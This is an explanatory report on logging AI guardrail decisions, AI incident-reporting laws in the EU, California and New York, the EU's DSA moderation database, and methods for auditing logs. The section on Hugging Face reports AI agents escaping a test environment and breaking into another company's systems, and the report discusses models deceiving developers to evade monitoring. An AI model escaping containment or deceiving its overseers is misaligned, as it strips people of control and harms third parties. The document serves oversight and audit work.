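CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, the text of prEN 18229-1, requires the provider to decide which events could reveal a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, and to keep reviewing that choice. It counts an expected change that doesn't occur as an event, so a transfer that a guardrail stopped could count even though no money moved. This partly supports the argument in issue 3244 that investigators need proof of actions a system considered but didn't carry out. But the provider has to log the stopped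 transfer only if it is relevant to one of the risks it identified. It might not have to log an attempt to steal the bank's own money, because damage to property counts as harm only when it could injure people or interfere with their rights.

The European draft is stricter about versions. It defines traceability under Article 12 as being able to reconstruct enough of the system's operation from the logs for an authority to verify that the system matched the version on the market. If that version included a guardrail, this would be very hard without knowing which filter was running and with what settings. For harm that can't be reversed, the provider must also keep logs until someone can identify the harm and attribute it. Six months could be too short, since a rejected borrower might complain after a year.

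Neither standard fixes field names. VDE says that ISO/IEC 24970 imposes no fixed schema, and the sample data structure in its annex is optional, but the provider must document whatever structure it uses. If one bank called a field `verdict` and another called it `decision`, an auditor could read both logs using their documentation, but comparing logs from forty banks would still require translating each bank's format. An OpenTelemetry or OCSF record could meet either standard if it contained the right information, but neither standard requires companies to use those formats.

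ISO/IEC 24970 and prEN 18229-1 are both close to completion. Smith reports that ISO/IEC 24970 had reached its final draft by June 2026. DIN, the German standards body, already uses the title ISO/IEC 24970:2026 on its project page, *Artificial intelligence*, but lists the European version as a final draft. CEN opened prEN 18229-1 for comment on 28 May 2026 and plans to publish it on 30 May 2027. CEN's *Improving the EN Development Process* describes a faster route, introduced in stages from late 2026, that normally skips the final vote, so prEN 18229-1 might appear sooner.

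The European draft also depends on two other standards, one on quality management and one on risk management. *BSI sets AI quality standard for EU high-risk systems* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that the British standards body published its edition of the quality management standard in July 2026. The risk management standard was still a draft when CEN circulated the logging text.

### What California and New York require

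California's SB 53 applies to frontier developers, companies that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The bank isn't one, although the developer of its chatbot's model may be. These companies must report a "critical safety incident", which Sidhu and colleagues quote as any of four events:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury
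- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, causing death or bodily injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk

The law defines a catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The fourth event doesn't require any harm, but it excludes deception during a test designed to elicit deception.

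New York's RAISE Act originally tied safety incidents to at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The final version uses California's definition but sets a shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that the act takes effect at the beginning of 2027, as does a similar Illinois law with the same deadline.

| | Who | To whom | How fast | From when |
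|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logging (Articles 12, 19, 26) | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems | Nobody, unless an authority asks | Keep for at least six months | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Monitoring after release (Article 72) | Providers of high-risk systems | Nobody, unless an authority asks | Continuous | In practice, probably the same dates |
| Serious incidents (Article 73) | Providers of high-risk systems | National authority | 2, 10 or 15 days | In practice, probably the same dates |
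| Serious incidents (Article 55) | Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay | August 2025 |
| SB 53 | Frontier developers | California's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days | January 2026 |
| SB 53, imminent risk of death or serious injury | Frontier developers | An appropriate authority | 24 hours | January 2026 |
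| RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | New York State | 72 hours | January 2027 |

### Whether any law requires reports of individual filter decisions

None of these laws requires a company to report individual filter decisions, although vendors and consultants sometimes present a standard guardrail record as a legal requirement. Article 12 requires that a system be able to record events, and the logs stay with the company unless an authority makes a reasoned request for them. The other reporting duties begin with an incident, so if the bank's filters block 2,000 messages in a month and nobody comes to harm, the bank owes no reports under these laws. The EU's Digital Services Act does require online platforms to do something closer to reporting individual filter decisions.

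The table shows how much each guardrail field would help a company covered by these laws. "Required" means that the company couldn't meet the duty without the information, whatever it calls the field. The first column assumes that the company follows the two logging standards and that their content doesn't change.

| | EU logs for high-risk systems | EU incident reports | California and New York reports |
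|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Required | Required | Required |
| Filter and policy version | Required if the filter is part of the system | Useful | Useful |
| Check failed to run | Required if relevant to an identified risk | Useful | Useful |
| Verdict and enforcement | Required if relevant to an identified risk | Useful | Useful |
| Threshold | Useful | Useful | Useful |
| Category | Useful | Useful | Useful |
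| Severity or score of the text | Useful | Irrelevant | Irrelevant |
| Message text | Useful, within privacy limits | Useful | Useful |
| Block rate | Useful | Irrelevant | Irrelevant |

The incident reports do not include the severity of a text because severity under those laws depends on what happened to people. California's form is also much shorter than a guardrail record. SB 53 requires the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a brief description, and whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of a model.

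The Omnibus added two prohibitions to the AI Act that have applied since 2 December 2026, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026). They cover AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. If a system isn't meant to generate such material but foreseeably could, its provider needs reasonable and adequate safeguards. The regulation's recitals, which explain the law's purpose, list "runtime prompt guardrails" and content filters among the options.

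A company with an image generator could therefore use guardrail records to help show that its filters were running and stopping such requests, though it wouldn't have to report each block to anyone. The safeguards must also demonstrably prevent the images or sufficiently reduce their likelihood, so the company would need test results as well as a log of blocks.

### What the thresholds missed at Hugging Face

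In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Arnold and Llerena (2026) recount in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, five days before OpenAI revealed its part in it.

California officials said the breach fell below the state's reporting threshold, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. OpenAI had lost control of its agents, but SB 53 counts a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury. SB 53's deception category would have required evidence that the agents deceived OpenAI itself and that the deception showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The breach probably would not have been reportable under New York's definition either. Fischer and Presta found that none of the AI breakouts up to the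 end of November had clearly met the reporting threshold.

OpenAI notified the EU's AI Office of the breach, but lawyers disagree about whether it had to. Fischer and Presta say the breach arguably caused none of the four harms in the AI Act's definition of a serious incident. The Commission has said in non-binding guidance that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, argue that the breach was reportable but that future ones may not be. The fundamental rights category seems the most flexible, because it is the only one of the four that doesn't mention death or use the word "serious". Stolen personal data might be enough to meet it, so whether an escape is reportable could depend on which files the agents happened to open.

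The law doesn't clearly define how severe an incident must be to require a report, and this uncertainty has practical effects. OpenAI notified the EU of one incident but, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, filed no formal report on a later one, known as the RubyGems incident, although the AI Office knew about it and was in contact with the company.

The AI Office can still ask questions without settling whether a report was due. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises reporting by Euronews, says the office judged the two companies' voluntary disclosures about the Hugging Face breach and a separate Anthropic incident insufficient. It then requested information on matters including security and how the companies monitor the use of their models. Constantin's *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026) notes that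 lawyers dispute how far the Act reaches in these cases. If the Act does apply, records of which checks ran and what they returned would be an obvious thing to request.

Whether an incident meets an outcome-based reporting threshold depends a good deal on luck. Suppose two agents escape their test environments in the same way. One reaches a hospital's scheduling system and a patient dies, while the other reaches a server with nothing important on it. The guardrail records might be identical until the last few minutes, and developers could learn the same lesson from both, but only the first would clearly require a report.

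California's deception category avoids this problem, but a developer can't recognise that a model evaded its monitoring without records of what the monitor checked and what the model did next. A developer that keeps poor records is therefore less likely to discover that it has something to report. Besides near-miss reporting, GovAI recommends specifying what data frontier developers must preserve and extending mandatory reporting to incidents in training, testing and internal use. The data requirement would improve guardrail records the most, since the other changes depend on having evidence to examine.

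### A required format or a voluntary one

The main argument for a legally required format is that companies have had little success agreeing on one voluntarily, as the stalled OpenTelemetry proposals show. The two logging standards won't solve this, because companies can comply with them using incompatible formats. A regulator could require a single set of fields and, within a year or two, compare incidents across all the companies it supervises.

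But the AI Act shows the danger of tying legal duties to standards that don't exist yet. Its high-risk duties were delayed by more than a year, partly because the standards were late. A compulsory guardrail schema might cause another delay, or be ready on time but with fields that suit older products. The ISO/IEC draft acknowledges that developers can't fully know what is important to log until a system is running. A provider can then revise its own logging rules in a day, but changing a legal format might take years. The draft also warns that logging adds costs and can slow the system down.

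Cost matters most for small firms, because connecting a filter to a required format takes about the same work however many messages pass through it. If that work costs €20,000 a year, a firm that handles 10 million messages a year would pay €0.002 per message, while a firm that handles 10,000 would pay €2. The Omnibus gives small and medium-sized companies a simplified form for technical documentation and makes quality management proportionate to a company's size, but neither change removes the duty to log.

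Voluntary standards can also be expensive for small firms. A firm with three filters has to learn three sets of fields, and it is far less able than a large bank to persuade a vendor to change them. If a few vendors serve thousands of firms, it would be cheaper for each vendor to produce the common fields once than for every customer to build its own translation.

The fairest rule would probably require commercial vendors to offer an export with only the time, the verdict, the filter's version and whether the check ran. Incident forms could add a field for the guardrail outcome. Categories and severity scales could stay voluntary, since filters differ too much on them for a law to settle. Free and open-source tools would need an exemption, like the one the Omnibus keeps for suppliers' written agreements, because a volunteer who maintains a small filter might otherwise stop offering it.

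## What the EU's database of content moderation decisions shows

The EU already has a compulsory format for records similar to those of guardrail interventions. Since September 2023, the Digital Services Act (DSA), its law on online services, has required the largest online platforms to file a structured record whenever they remove or restrict a user's content. The requirement was extended to other platforms in February 2024. The law defines online platforms as services that store what users provide and show it to the public, such as social networks, app stores and marketplaces. The European Commission publishes the records in a database, which in September 2026 listed 367 active platforms and held 3.8 billion records from the previous six months.

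### What a platform files

Suppose the bank's customer had posted the threat against the branch manager on a social network instead of typing it into the chatbot. If the network removed the post, it would owe the customer a "statement of reasons", which explains the decision so that the customer can challenge it. It would also have to send the statement to the database, without personal data. The main entries might be:

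| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Restriction | Visibility: content removed |
| Ground | Breaks the platform's own terms |
| Category | Violence |
| More specific keyword (optional) | Blank |
| Facts | The post broke our rules on violence |
| Type of content | Text |
| Language (optional) | Blank |
| Dates | Posted 3 November, removed 3 November |
| Territory | The whole European Economic Area |
| Automated detection | Yes |
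| Automated decision | Fully |

The full schema has 35 fields, according to *Towards More Granular Reasoning* (Ranucci, Leijten and Graus, 2026). The European Commission says platforms first test their submissions in a practice environment, then file through an API or a web form. One API call can include up to 100 statements. Anyone can search for a statement for six months and download it for 18 months, after which only totals stay public.

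The schema has no field for a filter's version, threshold or score, or for a check that failed to run. Platforms file no statement for posts that pass, so nobody can calculate a block rate. *The DSA Transparency Database* (Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci, 2025) therefore divides the number of statements by monthly users instead. By that measure, TikTok filed about 30 times as many statements as YouTube, which could mean that it moderates more strictly, that its users post more, or that the two companies count differently.

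### Three readings of "automated"

Trujillo and colleagues examined all 353 million statements that eight large social networks filed in the database's first 100 days. They compared these with the networks' transparency reports, which the DSA also requires and which give totals for several months at a time.

X had the most inconsistencies. It marked both the detection and the decision as manual in all 466,400 of its statements. Yet in its transparency report, X attributed 36.5% of its 56,000 actions on content and 74.3% of its 2 million actions on accounts to automated tools. The two periods overlap only partly, so the totals didn't have to match, but that is unlikely to explain why X reported no automation in its statements. X also reported acting on every item on the day it was posted, which would be surprising if all the work was manual.

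Facebook and Instagram said in their reports that they removed 94% and 98% of violating content automatically, but in the database they marked almost all their decisions as partially automated and none as "fully automated". TikTok's share of automated removals was instead higher in the database (95%) than in its report (45%).

The schema is partly at fault. Its documentation defines "fully automated" as a decision process without human intervention, but doesn't define where that process begins or ends. If staff check a sample of a filter's decisions every week, a company can argue that people are involved in all of them. Trujillo and colleagues suggest counting human involvement only if someone looked at the particular post or account. A guardrail record with a field for human review would need the same rule.

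Papaevangelou and Votta (2025), in *Trading nuance for scale?*, found the same contradiction in X's data. This is only weak confirmation, because their 439 million statements came from the same eight networks over four months that included the earlier study's entire period. They mainly studied the territory each decision covered, and found that the networks applied 99% of their decisions across the whole EU or European Economic Area. None of the networks reported the language of the content. Leaving that out would be a serious omission in reports on AI filters, which can miss far more in some languages than in others.

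A later study, *A Year of the DSA Transparency Database* (Shahi, Tessa and colleagues, 2025), is better evidence that the problems lasted. It analysed 1.58 billion statements from March to October 2024. X still marked 99% of its recent decisions as manual. On one day, TikTok filed more than 12,000 statements in which the moderation apparently happened before the content was published. These were only about 0.1% of its statements that day, but a basic check of the dates would have rejected them all. The designers of a guardrail schema could add such checks with very little effort.

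### Instagram's missing accounts

Sekwenz, Wagner and de Bruijn (2025), in *From Reports to Reality*, compared the account terminations in four of Instagram's transparency reports with the database.

| | Transparency report | Database |
|---|---|---|
| Report 1 | 9.5 million | 0.1 million |
| Report 2 | 15.4 million | 9.0 million |
| Report 3 | 18.0 million | 12.6 million |
| Report 4 | 18.5 million | 23.7 million |

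The first row looks the worst, but it is the least informative because the database opened only in the last week of that reporting period. The other rows are harder to dismiss, especially because the difference reverses direction in the fourth.

Different definitions may explain some of the discrepancy. Instagram counts "terminations" in its reports, but its statements refer to "restrictions", which could include temporary suspensions. Instagram has also acknowledged that it generates some of its statements from logs after moderation. The comparison can't establish which of Instagram's figures is right.

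The reports were also hard to compare with each other. In the first, Instagram counted 76.3 million removals, but the named categories accounted for only 4.9 million. The second added a spam category, which accounted for 29.6 million of the 37.0 million removals. Spam was probably a large part of the unexplained remainder in the first report, but someone who read only the named categories would have thought the spam was new.

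### A category that fits almost everything

Every statement needs one main category. In the first 100 days, the eight networks put an average of 42.7% of their statements in "scope of platform service", which covered nudity, age limits, forbidden goods and language requirements, among other things. Shahi and colleagues found that the average was still 41.0% in the last 100 days of their study. YouTube and Snapchat had used the category considerably less by then, but Facebook, Instagram, LinkedIn and X had used it more.

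Platforms could add detail with the optional keywords but seldom did. YouTube attached a keyword to about 83% of its early statements, but the keyword was always "other".

Ranucci and colleagues argue that the categories are partly responsible for this. There are now 17, including a catch-all for any other violation of the provider's terms. The catch-all's keywords include age restrictions and forbidden goods, although protection of minors and unsafe products have their own categories. A marketplace that removes an advert for a banned knife could truthfully choose either the specific category or the catch-all.

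They also had a language model, GPT-4.1, sort passages from 447 policy documents into the categories. The model assigned more passages to the catch-all than to any other category, even though it had no legal risk to avoid. This is weak evidence, because a human annotator agreed with only 12% of the model's catch-all labels in a small test. The overlapping keywords are more convincing, since anyone can see them in the schema.

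Ranucci and colleagues cite an estimate by Kaushal and colleagues (2024) that more than 99.8% of statements rely on a platform's own terms rather than on a law. This figure describes the grounds for decisions. It doesn't measure use of the catch-all category, because a platform that removes a threat under its own rules can still file the removal under violence.

Their most useful proposal for AI services is a second compulsory field that records the kind of rule, such as a rule against harm, a commercial condition or a limit on who may hold an account. Anthropic's `frontier_llm` refusals, for example, enforce a restriction in its commercial terms. Anthropic would have to report them under "other" if the list contained only harms.

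### What the new template repaired

The transparency reports used to differ so much in structure that it was difficult to compare platforms or add up their figures, as *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (2025) pointed out. The European Commission has since introduced a machine-readable template for them. Its *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026) gives July 2025 as the adoption date, but the regulation containing the template dates from November 2024. Companies had to publish their first reports in the new format by late February 2026. The template and the database now share the same categories and keywords.

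| Problem | Has the template repaired it? |
|---|---|
| Reports came in different formats | Yes |
| Reports and database used different categories | Yes, though companies may still apply them differently |
| Automation figures contradicted each other | No, but contradictions should be easier to find |
| Platforms relied on a catch-all category | No |
| Platforms left optional fields blank | No |
| Outsiders couldn't see the moderated content | No |

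The catch-all category was still the most reported violation in September 2026. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (2026) studied reporting under the new rules. According to Ranucci and colleagues' summary, platforms still followed different procedures even though the specifications were clear. The studies of X's statements end in 2024, so they can't show whether X has changed its practice since.

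The last row is the hardest to fix because the database omits the moderated content to protect privacy. If a platform mistakes a joke for a threat, its statement looks the same as one for a real threat. The DSA lets approved researchers request more data from the largest platforms, but according to Ranucci and colleagues this access has not proved reliable.

### What the database made possible

Papaevangelou and Votta describe the main benefit as "observability". Outsiders can follow what platforms do almost as it happens, instead of waiting for each company to choose what to disclose. Researchers, campaigners and journalists can all download the same files without asking a platform's permission.

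The contradiction in X's figures is probably the best example. Researchers found it because X had to describe the same activity in two sources, which they could compare. Papaevangelou and Votta add that the Commission may now use such findings in its proceedings against X.

Specific labels can also help researchers identify individual events. In September 2024, LinkedIn's average delay in moderating content jumped. Its statements placed the moderated comments in the category for harm to civic discourse or elections, and the dates showed that the comments were about 45 days old. Shahi and colleagues could so link them to election misinformation from mid-July, between the European Parliament election and the vote on the Commission's president. They couldn't do the same for a wave of account suspensions on TikTok because TikTok's explanations were too general. In *When Transparency Falls Short*,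 Tessa, Shahi and colleagues (2026) extended this analysis and still found no meaningful change in the networks' moderation around the election, though they caution that the database's structure may have hidden one.

*Record Sufficiency* (2026), which tests what a decision record must preserve, doesn't treat the database's gaps as a defect, because the database is meant to provide transparency at scale and must exclude personal data. That is a fair reason to leave out the posts but a weaker one for leaving out the language field, since a language code would seldom identify anyone on a network with millions of users.

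### ChatGPT's position

One AI chatbot, ChatGPT, now falls under the DSA's strictest tier, although it apparently does not have to file statements. The European Commission announced on 31 August 2026, in *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, that ChatGPT was a "very large online search engine". The Commission allows four months for compliance, until January 2027, although *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives the deadline as the end of November.

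The extra duties include risk assessments, independent audits, access for researchers and transparency reports (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026, *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*). ChatGPT's search function has 159.1 million users in the EU. It is less clear how far the duties cover ChatGPT conversations without a web search. Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that OpenAI may have to include the chat function in its risk assessment as a "related system".

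The database collects statements only from online platforms, and the Commission has designated ChatGPT as a search engine, so OpenAI doesn't seem to have to submit a statement each time ChatGPT refuses a request. OpenAI will have to publish moderation totals twice a year, but these may leave out most refusals, because the DSA's moderation rules mainly concern content that users provide, and a refusal withholds an answer from ChatGPT.

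### Why AI filters are a harder case

A statement about a public post usually reveals little that the post itself didn't, but a record of a private prompt can reveal that someone asked for help. If a small clinic's chatbot published a record showing that it blocked a message about self-harm, written in Estonian, at 2:14 on a Sunday morning, a relative might be able to work out who wrote the message without reading it.

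The number of records depends on what counts as a decision. If each of ChatGPT's 159.1 million EU search users sent 100 prompts a month, and filters checked every prompt and every answer, there would be 31.8 billion results a month, about 50 times what the EU's database receives. If the filters blocked 0.2% of the prompts, as in the bank's earlier example, there would be 31.8 million blocks a month, about a twentieth of what the database receives. Recording only the blocks would be manageable, but calculating a block rate also requires records of the checks that found nothing, which are far more numerous.

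When a guardrail intervenes, there is usually no publisher to notify. The author of a removed post may not know why it was removed and may want it restored. A customer using a bank's chatbot sees a refusal immediately, can reword the message, and has lost nothing that the bank could restore. A formal statement for every refusal would mostly tell people what they already knew. Statements would be more useful when the bank closes someone's account, or when a guardrail changes something without the customer noticing, such as by masking part of a prompt.

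Finally, if a platform keeps a copy of a removed post, a researcher or a court can later judge whether the removal was right. When a filter blocks a prompt before the model answers, a reviewer can judge the prompt if the bank has kept it, but can't know whether the answer would have been harmful.

### Individual records, samples or totals

Publishing every AI filter decision would therefore reduce privacy more than publishing decisions about public posts does, and would help the people affected less. Monthly totals are a better choice for public release. The bank could publish a report like the earlier one for Filter B, broken down by category, and replace any count below ten with "fewer than 10" so that nobody can identify an individual.

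But totals also hide mistakes. A company that mislabels its decisions will publish wrong totals, and nobody could find TikTok's impossible dates in a monthly figure. An auditor therefore needs confidential access to some of the underlying records.

A random sample would often be enough. Suppose X had really automated 74.3% of the decisions it filed as manual. If an auditor picked ten at random and could find out how X had made them, the chance that all ten were manual would be:

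```text
(1 − 0.743)^10 ≈ 0.0000013, or about 1 in 800,000
```

The auditor would almost certainly discover the error without anyone publishing 466,400 records, as long as X didn't choose the ten.

Samples are less reliable for detecting short events. LinkedIn filed about 293,000 statements in eight months, or roughly 1,200 a day, so a 1% sample would contain about 12 a day. A sample that small could easily miss a brief wave of election misinformation, but daily totals by category would probably show it. An AI service should therefore publish totals, give auditors a sample, and keep the individual records for investigations and complaints.

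Some AI services also host material that users make public, such as generated images in an open gallery. If the service removes one of those images, it has taken down a public item and has an author to notify, so an individual statement of reasons makes as much sense as it does on a social network.

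## Checking that the records are complete and true

An auditor can check a random sample of records to see whether the bank labelled those decisions correctly. But the sample can't include decisions the bank never recorded, so the auditor also needs evidence from outside the bank's log.

The audit has to start from a claim that someone could disprove. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, argues that an auditable claim needs a policy and version, the actions and period it covers, obtainable records with named writers, and a rule for deciding the result. Instead of saying that "guardrails check every message", the bank could say that in November its threat filter, at policy version 7, finished checking every prompt before the model answered. One prompt that reached the model unchecked that month would disprove the claim.

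### Which layers keep records

The auditor first lists every place where a request can be blocked or changed: the model provider's filter, the gateway, the bank's application and the agent's tool calls. The auditor then sends a few marked test messages, such as a threat, a phone number and a forbidden tool call, to see which layers leave a record. Some records may arrive late or never reach the bank. According to Sidhu and colleagues, providers also run slower classifiers on conversations they have already flagged, and periodically review stored logs.

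The auditor also needs to know who writes each record and who could change it. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined 16 frameworks for running AI agents. In every one, only the software that ran the agent wrote the agent's record. Three kept a log to which that software could only add entries, and the other 13 kept nothing that an outsider could check.

### Matching the records to the bill

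Model providers count requests because they charge for them, and the bank can't edit those counts. Suppose the provider billed the bank for a million requests in November, and 997,400 of them have guardrail records. The other 2,600 need explaining. With invented figures, the auditor might find this:

| Explanation | Requests | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The filter timed out and the application carried on | 1,400 | Errors in the application's log |
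| Staff tested the model directly | 700 | Staff account names |
| The application sent a request twice but kept one record | 300 | Shared request identifier |
| Unknown | 200 | None |

The 1,400 timeouts disprove the bank's claim. The auditor should also check what those messages had in common. If very long messages make the filter time out, a customer could get a threat past it by padding the message.

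The auditor has to match individual requests, because totals can hide missing records. Suppose the bank's own filter also blocked 2,000 prompts before they reached the model. Those prompts have guardrail records but no bill, so the bank has 999,400 guardrail records and only 600 seem to be missing. Zhao recommends checking the bill against the log to find missing records, and the log against the bill to find records of requests that may never have happened.

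Providers also differ in how they charge for blocked prompts. Microsoft bills for a prompt that its content filter rejects with a 400 error, but not for a failed login or a request over the rate limit. It now warns that status codes alone don't determine whether it bills a request. On Bedrock, AWS charges for the guardrail check that blocked a prompt but not for the model. Anthropic's charges for refusals depend on the category. The auditor should therefore ask for usage data on each request, since an invoice may show only the number of tokens.

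Some mismatches between records and events are accidental. In *No Decision Without a Record*, Shaw (2026) tested a service that decides whether an agent's tool calls may run, deliberately breaking parts of it during 155,946 requests. The service recorded 287 decisions that the client never received and 4,548 that arrived after the client's two-second deadline. A record of "allow" therefore doesn't prove that the action went ahead. In a separate test, 65 calls had two records because the client had stopped waiting and written its own.

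### Replaying decisions

Next, the auditor reruns a sample of old messages through the filter, using the settings for the policy version in each record. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (2026) points out that anyone can reproduce a decision from its recorded inputs if the check is deterministic, meaning the same input always gives the same result. Word lists and phone number patterns are deterministic, so even one mismatch needs an explanation.

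Classifiers are harder to replay. Suppose the auditor replays 500 classifier decisions and 12 come out differently. The auditor could run the same 500 again to see how often the results vary by chance. If only two change, something else probably caused most of the 12, and the dates may show what. If all 12 decisions were made before the vendor updated its classifier on 14 November, the update is the likely cause. If all 12 came after an employee edited the settings, the bank may have changed its policy without changing the version number. AWS updates its classifiers automatically, so the bank may be unable to run the old one.

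Replay also requires the original text. If the bank has replaced a phone number with the label "PHONE", the filter will find nothing to mask the second time. Replacing the number with a made-up one in the same format avoids this. A perfect replay shows that the filter worked as the bank described, but the filter may still have been wrong.

### Reading what the filters allowed

To find out what the filters missed, people have to read messages that passed. Suppose they read 3,000 randomly chosen allowed requests and find no violations. The true rate could still be about 0.1%, because a rate that high would produce a clean sample 5% of the time:

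```text
(1 − rate)^3,000 = 0.05
rate ≈ 3 / 3,000 = 0.1%
```

The auditor can therefore conclude only, at 95% confidence, that the filters missed no more than about 1,000 violations per million allowed requests. In the earlier comparison, Filter A missed 100 per million and Filter B missed 300. The chance of finding no violations in the sample would be about 74% with A and 41% with B, so a clean sample is weak evidence of which filter the bank is using. To lower the limit to 100 per million, the auditor would need to read about 30,000 messages, which would take 500 hours at a minute each.

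The auditor can get a better estimate by reading more of the requests that a classifier scored as risky. Suppose a million allowed requests include 300 violations, and 270 of those are among the 10,000 requests with the highest scores.

| | Random sample | Sample by score |
|---|---|---|
| Read from the 10,000 highest scores | About 30 | 1,000 |
| Read from the other 990,000 | About 2,970 | 2,000 |
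| Violations found, on average | 0.9 | 27 |
| Typical error in the estimate of 300 | About 320 | About 130 |

As with the unevenly sampled traces earlier, the auditor has to weight the results, counting each violation from the high-scoring group as 10 and each violation from the other group as 495.

However, this improves the estimate but not the upper limit on violations. If the 2,000 sampled low-scoring messages contain none, the other low-scoring messages could still contain up to about 1,500 violations at 95% confidence, a weaker limit than the random sample gave. The scores should preferably come from a different classifier, so that the filter isn't used to check itself.

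Pinterest uses a version of this method to estimate how often users see content that breaks its rules. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) reports that sampling with risk scores found 6 to 11 times as many violations in samples of the same size. In a simulation, using the scores narrowed the range of uncertainty by 46%. But relying on them too heavily made the range almost three times wider than moderate use did, because a few low-scoring items then counted for too much.

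Reviewers' mistakes also matter when violations are rare. With Filter B, a random sample of 3,000 messages will contain about one real violation. If reviewers wrongly label 0.1% of harmless messages as violations, they will also flag about three harmless ones in that sample. A second person should therefore read every message that the first reviewer flags.

### Testing whether someone could alter the log

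A hash function turns any text into a short value, and changing a single character produces a completely different value. In a hash chain, each record's hash also covers the hash before it:

```text
hash 1 = H(starting value + record 1)
hash 2 = H(hash 1 + record 2)
hash 3 = H(hash 2 + record 3)
```

If an employee changes "allow" to "block" in record 2, hash 2 no longer matches the record. But the employee could recalculate every hash from hash 2 onwards, and the chain would look correct again. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a system for authorising agents' actions, can detect such a rewrite only by comparing the chain with a separately stored copy of its latest hash.

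An outside timestamp provides such a copy. *Mandato* (2026), another system for controlling agents, groups its records into batches and has a timestamping service certify that each batch's hash existed at a given time. If the bank did this every hour, an employee could secretly rewrite only the records made since the last timestamp. The service receives only a hash, so no customer's message leaves the bank.

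The auditor can test all of this except the last row, which is the most important, on a copy of the log.

| Change | Hash chain alone | With outside timestamps |
|---|---|---|
| Edit one record | Detected | Detected |
| Delete one record from the middle | Detected | Detected |
| Delete the last ten records | Not detected | Detected if a timestamp covers them |
| Edit a record and recalculate the chain | Not detected | Detected if a timestamp covers it |
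| Never record an event | Not detected | Not detected |

Shaw's experiment shows how a log can lose records without anyone tampering with it. In one set of five runs, the database confirmed each record before saving it to disk, and crashes erased the records of seven decisions that clients had already received. Every hash chain still passed verification. Dai and colleagues made an agent's software write false records, leaving out the model's reply in 14 runs and inventing a sentence in another 14. The hash chain passed verification in all 28 runs.

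An auditor who has only the operator's records can't tell whether the operator left out a violation. Zhao proves this by comparing two cases in which the records are identical, although in one of them the operator omitted a violation. *Mandato* says that an auditor can use its log and timestamps to verify completeness without trusting the operator. That may be true of records that reached the log before a timestamp, but it can't be true of events that the operator never logged. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a similar logging system, explicitly excludes completeness from its goals.

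Numbering the records helps a little to reveal missing ones. In *HANSARD* (2026), a design for investigating agents, a missing record leaves a gap in the numbers, but only if the event went through a monitored channel.

The best remedy is a second record kept by someone else. Dai and colleagues kept a separate ledger of the messages between the agent's software and the model, and compared it with the agent's record in both directions. The comparison caught 64 of 66 alterations in one test and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. The best AI model that read the records without the ledger noticed only about half of the alterations. The ledger also revealed that SWE-agent, a widely used programming agent, had left rejected model replies out of its records in 19 of 28 runs, a fault that nobody had planted. Comparing the bank's log with the provider's bill is a simple version of the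 same check.

The bank can also avoid losing some records by saving each one before its application acts on the decision. Shaw's service worked this way in its normal configuration and lost no decision that it had returned to a client. Writing the record took about 45% of the server's time per decision, and one customer's chain could handle about 58 decisions a second on a laptop. That is plenty for the bank, whose million requests a month average 0.4 a second.

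Shaw's service refuses to answer when it can't save a record, so a database failure could take the bank's chatbot offline. Operators can instead let actions proceed and save a "gap marker" showing that they ran without a decision. The bank could use gap markers for its chatbot and refuse large transfers during a failure. The markers would also have explained the 1,400 timeouts immediately.

### Keeping the text without exposing customers

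Replaying decisions and reading allowed messages both require text that the bank may not want to keep. OpenTelemetry leaves text out by default but describes two ways to keep it, either in the trace itself or in separate storage with only a reference in the trace. It recommends separate storage when a live service handles sensitive data, because the bank can then restrict access to the text without restricting access to the traces. The software can save text there even when sampling drops the trace, so the auditor's sample needn't depend on which traces were kept.

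Providers can also keep a hash in place of the text, as the hospital system ClinGuard does in its safety reports. But a plain hash of a short message is easy to reverse by guessing. A seven-digit phone number has only ten million possible values, and a computer that tries a billion hashes a second could test them all in a hundredth of a second. Someone could also hash a long list of common sentences and find out which customers had written about self-harm.

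A keyed hash adds a secret to the calculation:

```text
plain hash:  H("555-0142")
keyed hash:  HMAC(secret key, "555-0142")
```

HMAC is a standard way of combining a key with a hash function. Testing a guess at a message requires the key, so the bank has to store it separately from the log. If the bank uses one key for everything, identical messages will have identical hashes. That helps it spot repeated attacks but may reveal that two customers wrote the same thing. Using a different random key for each message avoids this.

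Keyed hashes also help when the bank deletes old text. *aiAuthZ* erases encrypted content after a set period but keeps the decision and a hash of the content, so the hash chain can still be verified. If that hash is unkeyed, someone could recover a short message by guessing. If the bank hashes each message with a separate key and deletes the key along with the text, guessing no longer works.

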